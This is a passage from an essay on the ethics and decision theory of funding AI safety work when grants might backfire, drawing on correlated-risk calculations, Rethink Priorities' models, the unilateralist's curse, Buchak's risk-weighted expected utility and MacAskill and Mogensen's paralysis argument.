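People sometimes repeat Karnofsky's odds without the condition. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), a post co-written by Luc Brinkman of Lens Academy, says Karnofsky thinks there is a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. That is a fair paraphrase if nearly every action affects the very long run one way or the other. But Wiblin expects that, over a few decades, almost all AI safety work will end up making no difference. If *q* is 1% and *p* is 51%, the chance that a grant does harm is about half of one percent.

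### Whether many grants are safer than one

Wiblin thought 51% was too pessimistic for the field as a whole, and Karnofsky agreed that many projects together have better odds than one. As calculated earlier, 10,000 independent grants with equal stakes, each with a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing harm, are together about 98% likely to do more good than harm.

But even a slight dependence between grants removes most of this gain. Suppose every grant's chance of helping rises or falls with some shared circumstance, such as whether companies act on the research they are given. The chance averages 51% but varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The outcomes of any two grants then have a correlation of only 0.04. With 10,000 grants, however, the overall result depends almost entirely on whether the shared chance is above 50%, which happens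 only about 54% of the time. The 10,000 grants give no more assurance than about 25 independent ones would, and adding another 10,000 would not help.

To be consistent, someone who thinks the whole field is 90% likely to do good, but each grant only 51% likely, must also believe that the correlation between grants is no more than about 0.0002. That is hard to believe when the projects share funders and theories and hope to influence the same handful of companies. This person should be either less confident in the field or more confident in the individual grants.

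Karnofsky also mentioned that the effects of some projects may be negatively correlated. If one grant helps to centralise power over AI and another helps to spread it, one is likely to do good if the other does harm. Funding both makes a large mistake less likely, but only because their effects partly cancel. If the effects were exact opposites, the two grants together would achieve nothing.

None of this changes the expected value of 100 grants, which is the sum of their separate expected values whatever the correlation between them. Wiblin's point should reassure someone who fears that the field as a whole will do harm, but it gives a donor who only maximises expected value no extra reason to fund the field. The point also holds only if *p* is above 50%. If each grant has a 49% chance of helping, 10,000 independent grants together are about 98% likely to do more harm than good.

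### Models that include a chance of backfire

In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities published a model comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. The model runs 150,000 simulations of each project. Each simulation draws a value for every uncertain quantity, such as how long humanity will last, and then randomly determines whether the project works, does nothing or backfires.

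The model came with placeholder settings, which users could change, for a very large project to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. They gave the project a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it did have one, it had a 70% chance of lowering the risk of extinction and a 30% chance of raising it, by 30% as much as a success would have lowered it. So *q* is 2.7%, *p* is 70% and *H* is 0.3*L*, and the expected value is

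0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) × *L* ≈ 0.016*L*.

With these settings, the chance of backfire reduces the project's value by only about 13%. The settings are far more favourable to AI safety than Karnofsky's odds. If *p* were 51% and harm equalled benefit, the same project would be worth about a thirtieth as much. How much backfire changes a model's result therefore depends on how likely and how severe the modeller assumes it to be.

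When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future in its simulations, the calculated expected value of projects to prevent extinction also swung between positive and negative from one run to the next. With the model's placeholder settings, a project would have an effect in only about 4,000 of 150,000 simulations, and would backfire in about 1,200 of those 4,000. Nearly all the value comes from the few simulations in which humanity survives for a very long time and spreads quickly through space, so the total can turn negative if the project backfires in one or two of them. The average stabilized only after billions of simulations.

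More computing power can solve that problem, but it cannot reveal whether the modellers left out an important connection. Rethink Priorities drew each quantity independently, and warned that the expected value might be massively negative if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space. A smaller invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that a small future and one 1,000 times as valuable are equally likely. A grant has a 71% chance of helping in the small future but only a 49% chance in the large one. On average it has a 60% chance of helping. But if the small future is worth 1 unit, the expected value is

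0.5 × 0.42 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.02) × 1,000 ≈ −9.8.

A donor who has good reason to believe that a grant will probably help may still be wrong to make it. The grant's expected value depends mostly on *p* in the futures where most is at stake, and people generally know least about those futures. If *p* is higher than average in them, the grant is worth more than its average odds suggest.

Rethink Priorities (2026) has since used this kind of modelling to create the Cross-Cause Fund, which launched in May and splits donations between causes. It supports GiveWell's grants in global health, an AI safety fund run by the donor-advice group Longview Philanthropy, and several funds for animals and other catastrophic risks. The fund's model combines 14 sets of moral and empirical views, some of which give extra weight to avoiding harm, so its recommendations are not those of a donor who only maximises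 expected value.

The recommendations also don't strongly favour either nets or AI safety. When the fund launched, about 46% of the money was to go to animal welfare. One reader thought this split made too little allowance for AI. The model already cut the value of other charities by 40%, because AI might cause a catastrophe or change the world so much that their work no longer matters. Rethink Priorities had chosen that figure after informally asking several people. It replied that raising the cut to 90% would not send much more money to AI safety. Another reader worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animals and catastrophic risks.

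The model in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* assumes that each fund becomes less effective as it grows, but does not distinguish between grants becoming less likely to succeed and grants becoming more likely to backfire. The distinction matters especially for a field that expects a lot of new money. If extra grants only become less likely to matter, their value falls towards zero and, at worst, the money is wasted. But if *p* falls from 60% to 45% as funders run out of good proposals, the last grants do net harm in expectation. Rethink Priorities also notes that one bad action in AI policy can damage related projects, which is less of a concern for health programmes in different countries.

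### Whether funders can improve the odds

When the odds are near even, small differences in a funder's judgement can greatly change the expected value of a grant, and even its sign. Suppose that 51% of proposals would help and 49% would do equal harm. A funder with modest judgement approves 80% of the helpful ones and 60% of the harmful ones. About 58% of the approved grants would then help, and the average approved grant would be worth about eight times as much as a proposal picked at random. But if exciting proposals tend to be riskier, the funder might instead approve 75% of the helpful ones and 80% of the harmful ones. Just under half of the approved grants would then help, and the programme as a whole would do net harm.

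A funder can't easily find out which kind of judgement it has. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* calls this problem hidden failure, where a project can have users, citations and funding but still achieve nothing or make things worse. For example, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites a report by the training programme MATS that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, including at AI companies. The figure is good evidence that the programme prepares people for such jobs, but whether the programme does good also depends on what its alumni do in those jobs.

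Donors who want to see a funder's estimates will find few. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for public estimates of how much good various AI safety charities do per dollar. The researcher Michael Dickens replied that nobody could produce such estimates with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said rough ones were possible, but the analyst would have to make up some inputs, and changing those inputs would radically change the results. He still thought people should make more of them. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had worked at GiveWell, added that estimates go out of date quickly. For example, a group that works with one political party may lose much of its value after an election.

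Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund suggested that people in AI safety publish little criticism of their colleagues because the field is small, they share their impressions privately, and criticizing colleagues in public takes a thick skin. He also thought that large funders gain little from publishing their analyses, since they will get money to distribute anyway and publication exposes them to criticism. A donor may therefore have to trust a funder's screening without being able to check it.

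Coefficient Giving says it tests opportunities against a minimum standard of cost-effectiveness whenever it can, though it may skip the full calculation for grants that are very small or hard to model. Its example is a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Regulators have to validate the scanner, use it, and then get manufacturers to reduce the lead, and the funder estimates the probability of each step. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting money, but multiplying these probabilities can only bring the expected value down towards zero. To find out whether a grant is harmful, the funder also has to include the ways it could make things worse.

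In the discussion that Trazzi started, a Longview staff member said that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates too, and advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe four problems that could make support for alignment research increase large-scale risks from AI, and suggest a way to reduce each one. Because alignment also has commercial value, they advise governments and others acting in the public interest to focus their support on alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

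### The unilateralist's curse

A field with many funders may support many harmful projects even if every funder has good judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the action more often than is best, because only one person has to overestimate its value.

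Suppose ten funders independently consider a harmful proposal, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that all ten reject it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one funds it about 65% of the time. The table extends the example to equal numbers of helpful and harmful proposals, with each funder independently judging any proposal correctly 90% of the time.

| Number of funders | Helpful proposals funded | Harmful proposals funded | Chance that a funded proposal helps |
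|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 65% | 61% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 88% | 53% |
| 40 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 50% |

With one such funder alone, the odds that a grant helps rather than harms are 90/10. With ten, they are roughly 60/40, and with 40, they are little better than if the funders had funded every project. The field as a whole also does less good, because the extra funders add many harmful grants and few helpful ones. This is a concern now that many Anthropic employees are about to become rich enough to fund projects independently.

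*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. The only donor willing to fund a project is in much the same position. In the example above, if nine competent funders have considered and rejected a proposal, a tenth who likes it should conclude that it is almost certainly harmful.

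Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people in this position from acting on their own judgement alone and encourages them, for example, to share information with the others or defer to the majority. If at least six of the ten funders had to agree, the harmful proposal would get funded about once in 7,000 times.

Requiring funders to agree can block good ideas, which often look bad to most people at first. Suppose that each of ten funders independently has a 30% chance of recognising an unusual but excellent proposal. If any one of them can fund it, it gets funded 97% of the time. If at least six must agree, it gets funded only about 5% of the time. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that conformity, loyalty to friends and the punishment of dissenters already hold back too many initiatives. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues' concession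 that the curse may have brought the amount of independent action closer to the best level.

Whether conformity helps therefore depends on which mistake is more common and more serious. For a study that few people will notice if it fails, the main risk is that nobody funds it. Caution makes more sense for a new frontier lab or a large political campaign, because one backer may be enough to start either and nobody else can easily undo the result. The example also exaggerates the curse for AI safety by treating the funders' errors as independent. Many of these funders know each other and rely on the same advisers, so they will often make the same mistakes. This makes one of them less likely to fund a project the others have rightly rejected, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that a project is good.

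Coefficient Giving wants more independent funders in the field, partly to correct its blind spots. It admits it was slow to recognise that technical safety work had become more valuable, and is glad a smaller fund was already supporting it. In arguing for more funders, it discusses good projects that go unfunded but not the harmful ones that extra funders might support.

Coefficient Giving also gives a reason not to read too much into a rejection. Its main donor, the foundation Good Ventures, declines some projects that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding. Some conservative policy groups, for instance, may not be a good fit for the foundation. Many organisations also want most of their money to come from elsewhere, so that they do not depend on one source. A new donor should therefore ask why others turned a project down. A rejection over budget or politics is little evidence of whether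 the project would do harm, but if the others expected it to backfire, the donor should take that as a serious warning, even if the donor's own estimate of its value is high.

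## Whether donors should give extra weight to not causing harm

The calculations so far give a life lost the same weight as a life saved. On the strong reading of premise 3, a donor should avoid harm even when doing so lowers expected value. Some people defend this by appealing to risk aversion, which means giving bad possible results more weight than their probability alone would give them. Others hold that causing harm is morally worse than failing to prevent it. A donor can accept either argument without the other.

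### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory of rational risk aversion, risk-weighted expected utility. The calculation starts from an option's worst possible result, since the donor is sure to get at least that. It then adds each possible improvement on that result, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting the improvement and the function *r* represents the donor's attitude to risk. An ordinary expected-value calculation multiplies each improvement by *p* itself.

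Suppose a grant has a 0.6 chance of being worth +100 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −100. The worst result is −100, and there is a 0.6 chance of doing 200 better, so the expected value is −100 + 0.6 × 200 = 20. A risk-averse donor might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², which turns 0.6 into 0.36. The grant then scores

−100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28.

A gift certain to be worth +10 scores 10 under both methods. The donor who maximises expected value makes the grant, while the risk-averse donor prefers the certain gift.

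Squaring the probability values an option at the average of the worse of two independent attempts. Two attempts at this grant both succeed 36% of the time, and otherwise the worse one is a failure, so the average is 36 − 64 = −28. With this weighting, the grant would need about a 74% chance of helping to match the certain gift. Under the much milder caution of *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.2, the grant with a 60% chance of helping scores about 8, which is still less than the certain gift.

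However, Buchak's theory gives extra weight to poor results in general, not to harm in particular. A grant that has a 0.6% chance of being worth +10,000 and otherwise does nothing can't hurt anyone. Its expected value is 60, but the donor who squares probabilities scores it at 0.36 and still prefers the certain +10. This kind of risk aversion is a reason to avoid long shots, including harmless ones, so it can lead a donor to bednets even if AI safety work never backfires. By contrast, a donor who gives each life lost double weight has no objection to a harmless long shot.

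People also disagree about whether donors may be risk-averse with benefits that belong to others. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that choosing for other people differs from choosing for oneself, and that donors should maximise expected welfare. Someone who turns down a good gamble with their own savings gives up their own expected gain, but a donor who turns one down gives up the expected gain of the people who might have received help. Buchak thinks that choosing for others can call for more caution. In a talk in July, Buchak (2026) argued that taking risks on another person's behalf is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens between people. If that is right, someone who gives priority to the worst-off people has some reason to give priority to the worst possible results too.

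### Risk to the world or risk to the donor's record

Donors who accept risk aversion still have to decide whether to be averse to risk in how well the world goes or to risk in the difference they themselves make. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction in *On the desire to make a difference*, and the two kinds of aversion can lead to opposite giving decisions.

In an invented example, there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, which would destroy 1,000 units of value. A gift of bednets adds 1 unit whether or not the catastrophe happens. An AI safety grant has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9%, which is also worth 1 unit. The table shows how a donor who squares probabilities would score each gift.

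| What the donor looks at | Bednets | AI safety grant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +1 | +1 |
| Improvement in the world's risk-weighted score | +1 | +1.8 |
| Risk-weighted score of the donor's own difference | +1 | −4.0 |

For a donor who cares about how well the world goes, catastrophe is the worst result, and the grant works like insurance against it. The chance of backfire needs no further penalty, because the 9.9% figure already includes it. A donor who cares about the difference they make sees a 0.3% chance of having prevented a catastrophe and a 0.2% chance of having caused one. Squaring almost doubles the weight of the 0.2% and makes the 0.3% nearly irrelevant. The strong reading of premise 3 therefore needs a difference-making view, on which donors should care about the change they cause and not only about how well the world goes.

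Buchak reaches a similar result about the world by comparing three kinds of programme with equal expected value. The first brings a steady improvement, as a malaria charity does. The second, which she calls existential insurance, makes an unlikely disaster less likely. The third, an existential lottery ticket, makes an unlikely but wonderful outcome more likely. A risk-averse donor ranks the insurance first and the lottery ticket last, and a risk-seeking donor does the reverse, so neither ranks the steady improvement first.

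AI safety funding works as insurance only if catastrophe is fairly unlikely. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were 90%, lowering it by a tenth of a percentage point would improve the world's score by only 0.2, and bednets would be the better choice. Survival would then be a lucky outcome, so the grant would be more like a lottery ticket. A risk-averse donor who is very pessimistic about AI therefore has less reason to fund safety work than one who thinks disaster is unlikely, if both expect the same reduction in risk.

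The choice between the two kinds of aversion also affects whether to split a gift. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor who thinks each of two health charities has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Giving to both could cut the chance of achieving nothing to 25%, which matters to a donor who worries about their own record. But a donor who cares about the world should look at everyone's giving together, and if others have already given heavily to one charity, the best hedge may be to give everything to the other.

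### When extinction is not the worst result

The insurance argument depends on extinction being about the worst thing that could happen. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, examines what follows if a worse outcome is possible. In his model, humanity might have a billion years of extraordinary happiness, a billion years of equally intense misery, a middling future or early extinction. He puts the chance of the happy future at one in 100,000 and of the miserable one at one in 10 million. The happy future therefore counts 100 times as much in an expected-value calculation, and preventing extinction looks extremely valuable.

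Pettigrew then applies *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, a moderate level of risk aversion at which an even chance of 100 units is worth about 35. The weight of the happy future falls to about one in 32 million, and the weight of the miserable one rises to about one in 7 million. The miserable future now counts nearly five times as much as the happy one, though it is still 100 times less likely. In the model, an imaginary charity that brings humanity to a peaceful end ranks above doing nothing, which ranks above a fund that prevents extinction.

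Pettigrew does not recommend this. He is agnostic about what to conclude, and expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind it. If the fund and the charity both spend part of their money on improving any surviving future, the fund can again be the better choice, depending on how risk-averse the donor is.

He also suggests that the conclusion might apply to people who are not risk-averse, because anyone choosing for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. His example is a climber who is leading a roped group towards a summit and cannot consult the others about a dangerous stretch. If three of the eight climbers would rather go down, he thinks the leader should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains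 the case more naturally. They add that present choices affect which people will exist and how cautious they will be, so future people's attitudes to risk cannot settle what to do now.

Their most practical objection is that extinction is a poor way to prevent misery. If two actions reduce the chance of a miserable future equally, the one that makes a good or middling future more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. Any realistic attempt to hasten extinction would also involve violence and would probably make a miserable future more likely.

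A donor who is risk-averse about how the world turns out still has a reason to be selective within AI safety. If survival under a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, work that only keeps humanity alive protects poorly against the worst outcomes. Work that prevents tyranny or the mistreatment of huge numbers of AI systems protects against them better, though it can also backfire.

### When the odds themselves are unclear

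Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options whose probabilities are known. In the standard example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Funding bednets is more like betting on the first urn than funding AI safety is, because trials narrow the range of reasonable estimates of bednets' direct effects.

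In one common model, the donor works out an option's expected value for every probability that seems reasonable, then takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest values. If the chance that the ±100 grant helps could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, its expected value is between 0 and 40. A donor who gives the lowest value three-quarters of the weight values the grant at 10, the same as the certain gift, and anyone more averse to ambiguity prefers the gift.

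Ambiguity aversion is a better basis than risk aversion about the world for preferring bednets. In Buchak's comparison, it is the only one of these attitudes that can rank the steady improvement first. But her model treats the existing chance of disaster as known and only the programme's effect on it as unclear. Greaves and colleagues point out that the risk of extinction is already very ambiguous, and they see no particular reason to expect that efforts to reduce it would add to that ambiguity.

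Whether ambiguity aversion counts against an AI safety grant depends on what the donor is unsure about. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is somewhere between 5% and 20%, and a grant would reliably remove a tenth of it. The range narrows to 4.5% to 18%, so a donor who dislikes ambiguity about the world has an extra reason to make the grant. If the donor is instead unsure whether the grant lowers or raises the risk, which is sign uncertainty, the range may widen. Ambiguity aversion therefore gives premise 3 some support even for a donor who cares only about how the world turns out. The long-run effects of bednets are also ambiguous, which weakens the contrast with AI safety funding for donors who count those effects.

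### What happens when many donors are cautious

Greaves and colleagues argue that people who are averse to risk in the difference they make are not acting out of pure benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better. In one of their arguments, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. One project adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Another adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 21. Both projects give the world an even chance of 10, but the second gives it an even chance of 21 instead of 20, so someone who cares only about the world should prefer the second. But a donor who squares probabilities and looks only at their own contribution scores the first project at 10 and the second at about 5, and so prefers the first.

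Greaves and colleagues' other argument concerns groups. Two people, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project that saves slightly fewer than two lives and a risky one that saves either four or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed, so if both people take the risk, they are certain to save four lives between them. If each is cautious about their own record, both choose the safe projects and together save slightly fewer than four. Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat.

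Something similar can happen with ordinary grants. Suppose 100 donors each choose between the ±100 grant and the certain +10, and the grants' results are independent. The certain gifts add up to 1,000, and the grants add up to 2,000 on average. The grants beat the gifts about 82% of the time, tie with them about 5% of the time, and do net harm less than 2% of the time. A single donor who squares probabilities and chooses for all 100 would score the grants at about 1,450 and make them. But if the 100 donors each square probabilities and look only at their own grant, each scores it at −28 and chooses the certain gift. This example is weaker than the case of Rio and Renzo, because the grants sometimes do worse than the gifts, but few people who wanted the best total would choose the gifts.

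This objection is much weaker when grants tend to fail together. With a correlation of only 0.04, as in the earlier example, the 100 grants do more good than the gifts only about two-thirds of the time and do net harm about 17% of the time. The one donor choosing for everybody scores them at about 750, less than the 1,000 from the certain gifts. If all 100 grants succeed or fail together, their score is −2,800. Because AI safety grants are likely to be correlated, a field this cautious about its combined effect could reasonably choose bednets too.

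Greaves and colleagues consider donors who care about the difference their group makes. They agree that this prevents collective defeat within the group, but ask why the group shouldn't include everyone. A donor who counts the combined effect of everyone's choices, including those of AI developers, is close to caring about how the world goes. For that donor, AI safety grants may again be good insurance.

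They argue that caring about the difference one makes oneself is not benevolence, but they do not say it is wrong. They suspect that many cautious donors want their own lives to have mattered, and someone who has probably saved several children has a better claim to having mattered than someone whose AI grant probably changed nothing. They doubt that this motive is coherent if the donor hoped to find meaning through benevolence. But a donor might also have a moral reason to care about their own effects, if causing harm is worse than allowing it.

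### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Suppose someone is driving to rescue five people from a rising tide, and a pedestrian who cannot move is blocking the only road. Most people think it would be wrong to run over the pedestrian to save the five. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) explain that this judgement requires two principles: first, that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it, and second, that they are also stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit. A donor needs the second principle to object to an AI safety grant that might prevent a catastrophe or cause one.

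Few people think harm outweighs any amount of good. *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism* explains how someone who gives extra weight to not causing harm can forbid killing one person to save three but permit killing one to save billions, because the benefit is so much larger in the second case. The enormous possible benefits of AI safety funding don't justify a grant in the same way if its possible harm is just as large, because increasing both equally leaves their ratio unchanged. At 60/40 odds of doing good rather than harm, the expected benefit is 1.5 times the expected harm, and at 51/49 it is only 1.04 times. A donor who wanted a ratio of at least three to one would need odds of at least 75/25.

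Bednets pass such a test easily in most places. By GiveWell's estimates, a typical campaign saves more than 400 children for every one who dies because people fish with the nets. In the worst fishing areas, the ratio is just under three to one. Of the reasons for premise 3, this one best matches the source of many people's unease about AI safety funding, because it concerns harm itself and pointing to high stakes isn't enough to answer it.

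Some philosophers reject the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* is sceptical of attempts to justify it. A child who dies of malaria loses as much as one who dies because of a donor's mistake. Defenders of the distinction can agree, because they think it concerns what each person is responsible for and not how bad a death is. But a donor who relies on the distinction may have to accept more deaths overall.

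### Whether a funder causes what others do

A funder seldom harms anyone directly. If a company uses a grantee's research to build a dangerous model, or a rival lab speeds up because a funded one exists, other people made those decisions. In a passage that MacAskill and Mogensen quote, the philosopher Warren Quinn suggests an exception for harms that are "remote from what we do" and that result more directly from someone else's wrongdoing.

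MacAskill and Mogensen reject this exception. They describe an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them to murder civilians and would otherwise buy them from a competitor. Selling the weapons seems wrong, even though someone else will do the killing and refusing would save nobody. If so, a donor can be responsible for more than the difference the gift makes. For example, even if another donor would have provided the money for the 2017 grant to OpenAI, that would not fully excuse the grant.

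An arms trader who sells to a dictator knows what the dictator will do, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted to make OpenAI safer and could reasonably have expected to succeed. A rival's reaction is even further removed from the funder, who neither pays the rival nor wants it to act. On a view that forbids causing harm, a donor therefore has more reason to avoid paying for a lab's work than to avoid funding research that a lab might misuse. In an expected-value calculation, however, a month of lost preparation time is equally bad whoever caused it.

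### The paralysis argument

Anyone who rejects AI safety grants because harm counts for more than benefit has to apply the same rule to bednets. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the rule would then forbid almost everything. Driving to the supermarket or helping an old lady across the road affects which children are born, and over the centuries those children and their descendants will cause some fatal car accidents and prevent others. Someone who does either has no reason to expect to cause more deaths than they prevent. But if each death caused counts for more than each death prevented, these distant effects add up to a strong reason to stay at home.

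MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to rolling magic dice for a prize of $1, when the roll will either save a stranger or kill one. Most people who think harm counts for more would refuse to roll. By the same reasoning, they should do as little as possible for the rest of their lives. MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd and offer it as a problem for the two principles. They also think the argument applies especially strongly to saving a child, because the child's whole life and all its consequences follow from the rescue.

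The philosopher James Lenman replies that people need not consider effects that nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that it is hard to say which effects those are. If people may ignore any result below a certain probability, then when they may ignore a tiny chance of killing one person, they may also ignore the same chance of killing a million, which seems clearly wrong.

Another reply is that an action is acceptable if it leaves nobody with worse prospects. The drive to the supermarket meets this standard because it is as likely to help any given person as to hurt them. Bednets meet it for the same reason, at least in their distant effects. An AI safety grant may meet it too. An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone, so a grant that lowers the risk on balance improves the prospects of nearly everyone alive. If the grant is more likely to help than to harm, this reply removes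 much of the objection to making it.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply as well. They imagine a town that buys an ambulance designed to run over a pedestrian whenever that would save more people on board. Everyone's chance of survival improves, but the purchase still seems wrong. Yet people accept ordinary ambulances, which drive fast and occasionally kill someone. The special ambulance seems objectionable because using it means deliberately killing a particular person to save others. An AI safety grant is more like an ordinary ambulance, because nobody chooses a victim.

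A donor could also limit the rule to harms with an identifiable cause. Critics can say how an AI safety grant might do harm, for example by producing research that makes models more capable, whereas nobody can say how a particular bednet would lead to a car accident in 200 years. This would restore some of the contrast between the two kinds of giving. But saving lives also has identifiable effects, such as larger populations and more farmed animals, which the donor would still have to weigh.

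MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. People can then justify acting, despite the harm they may cause, by choosing actions with large enough expected long-term benefits. This favours goals like that of AI safety funding over bednets. But it helps only if the donor can find work that is clearly more likely to improve the long-term future than to damage it, which is in doubt for many AI safety grants.

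### Whether any option is safe

Defenders of ambitious giving sometimes say that no option is safe when the stakes are high. If there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, a donor who buys bednets leaves it at 10%. This is a good answer to someone who wants to avoid bad outcomes, whoever causes them, because giving up a chance to lower the risk is a loss.

The danger from AI remains if a donor gives to proven aid instead, but this is a weaker objection to a donor who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it. The more likely AI safety work is to help, the more good that donor gives up to avoid causing harm. If the work has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing harm, the sacrifice may be small in proportion to the possible harm. If the chances are 90% and 10%, the sacrifice would be hard to defend to the people who might have survived had the donor funded the work.

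A view of causation broad enough to make funders responsible for what their grantees do also applies to people who advise donors, because advice influences what happens just as a grant does. If a critic persuades someone to stop funding AI safety, and the lost grant would have prevented a catastrophe, then on this view the critic helped to cause the catastrophe.
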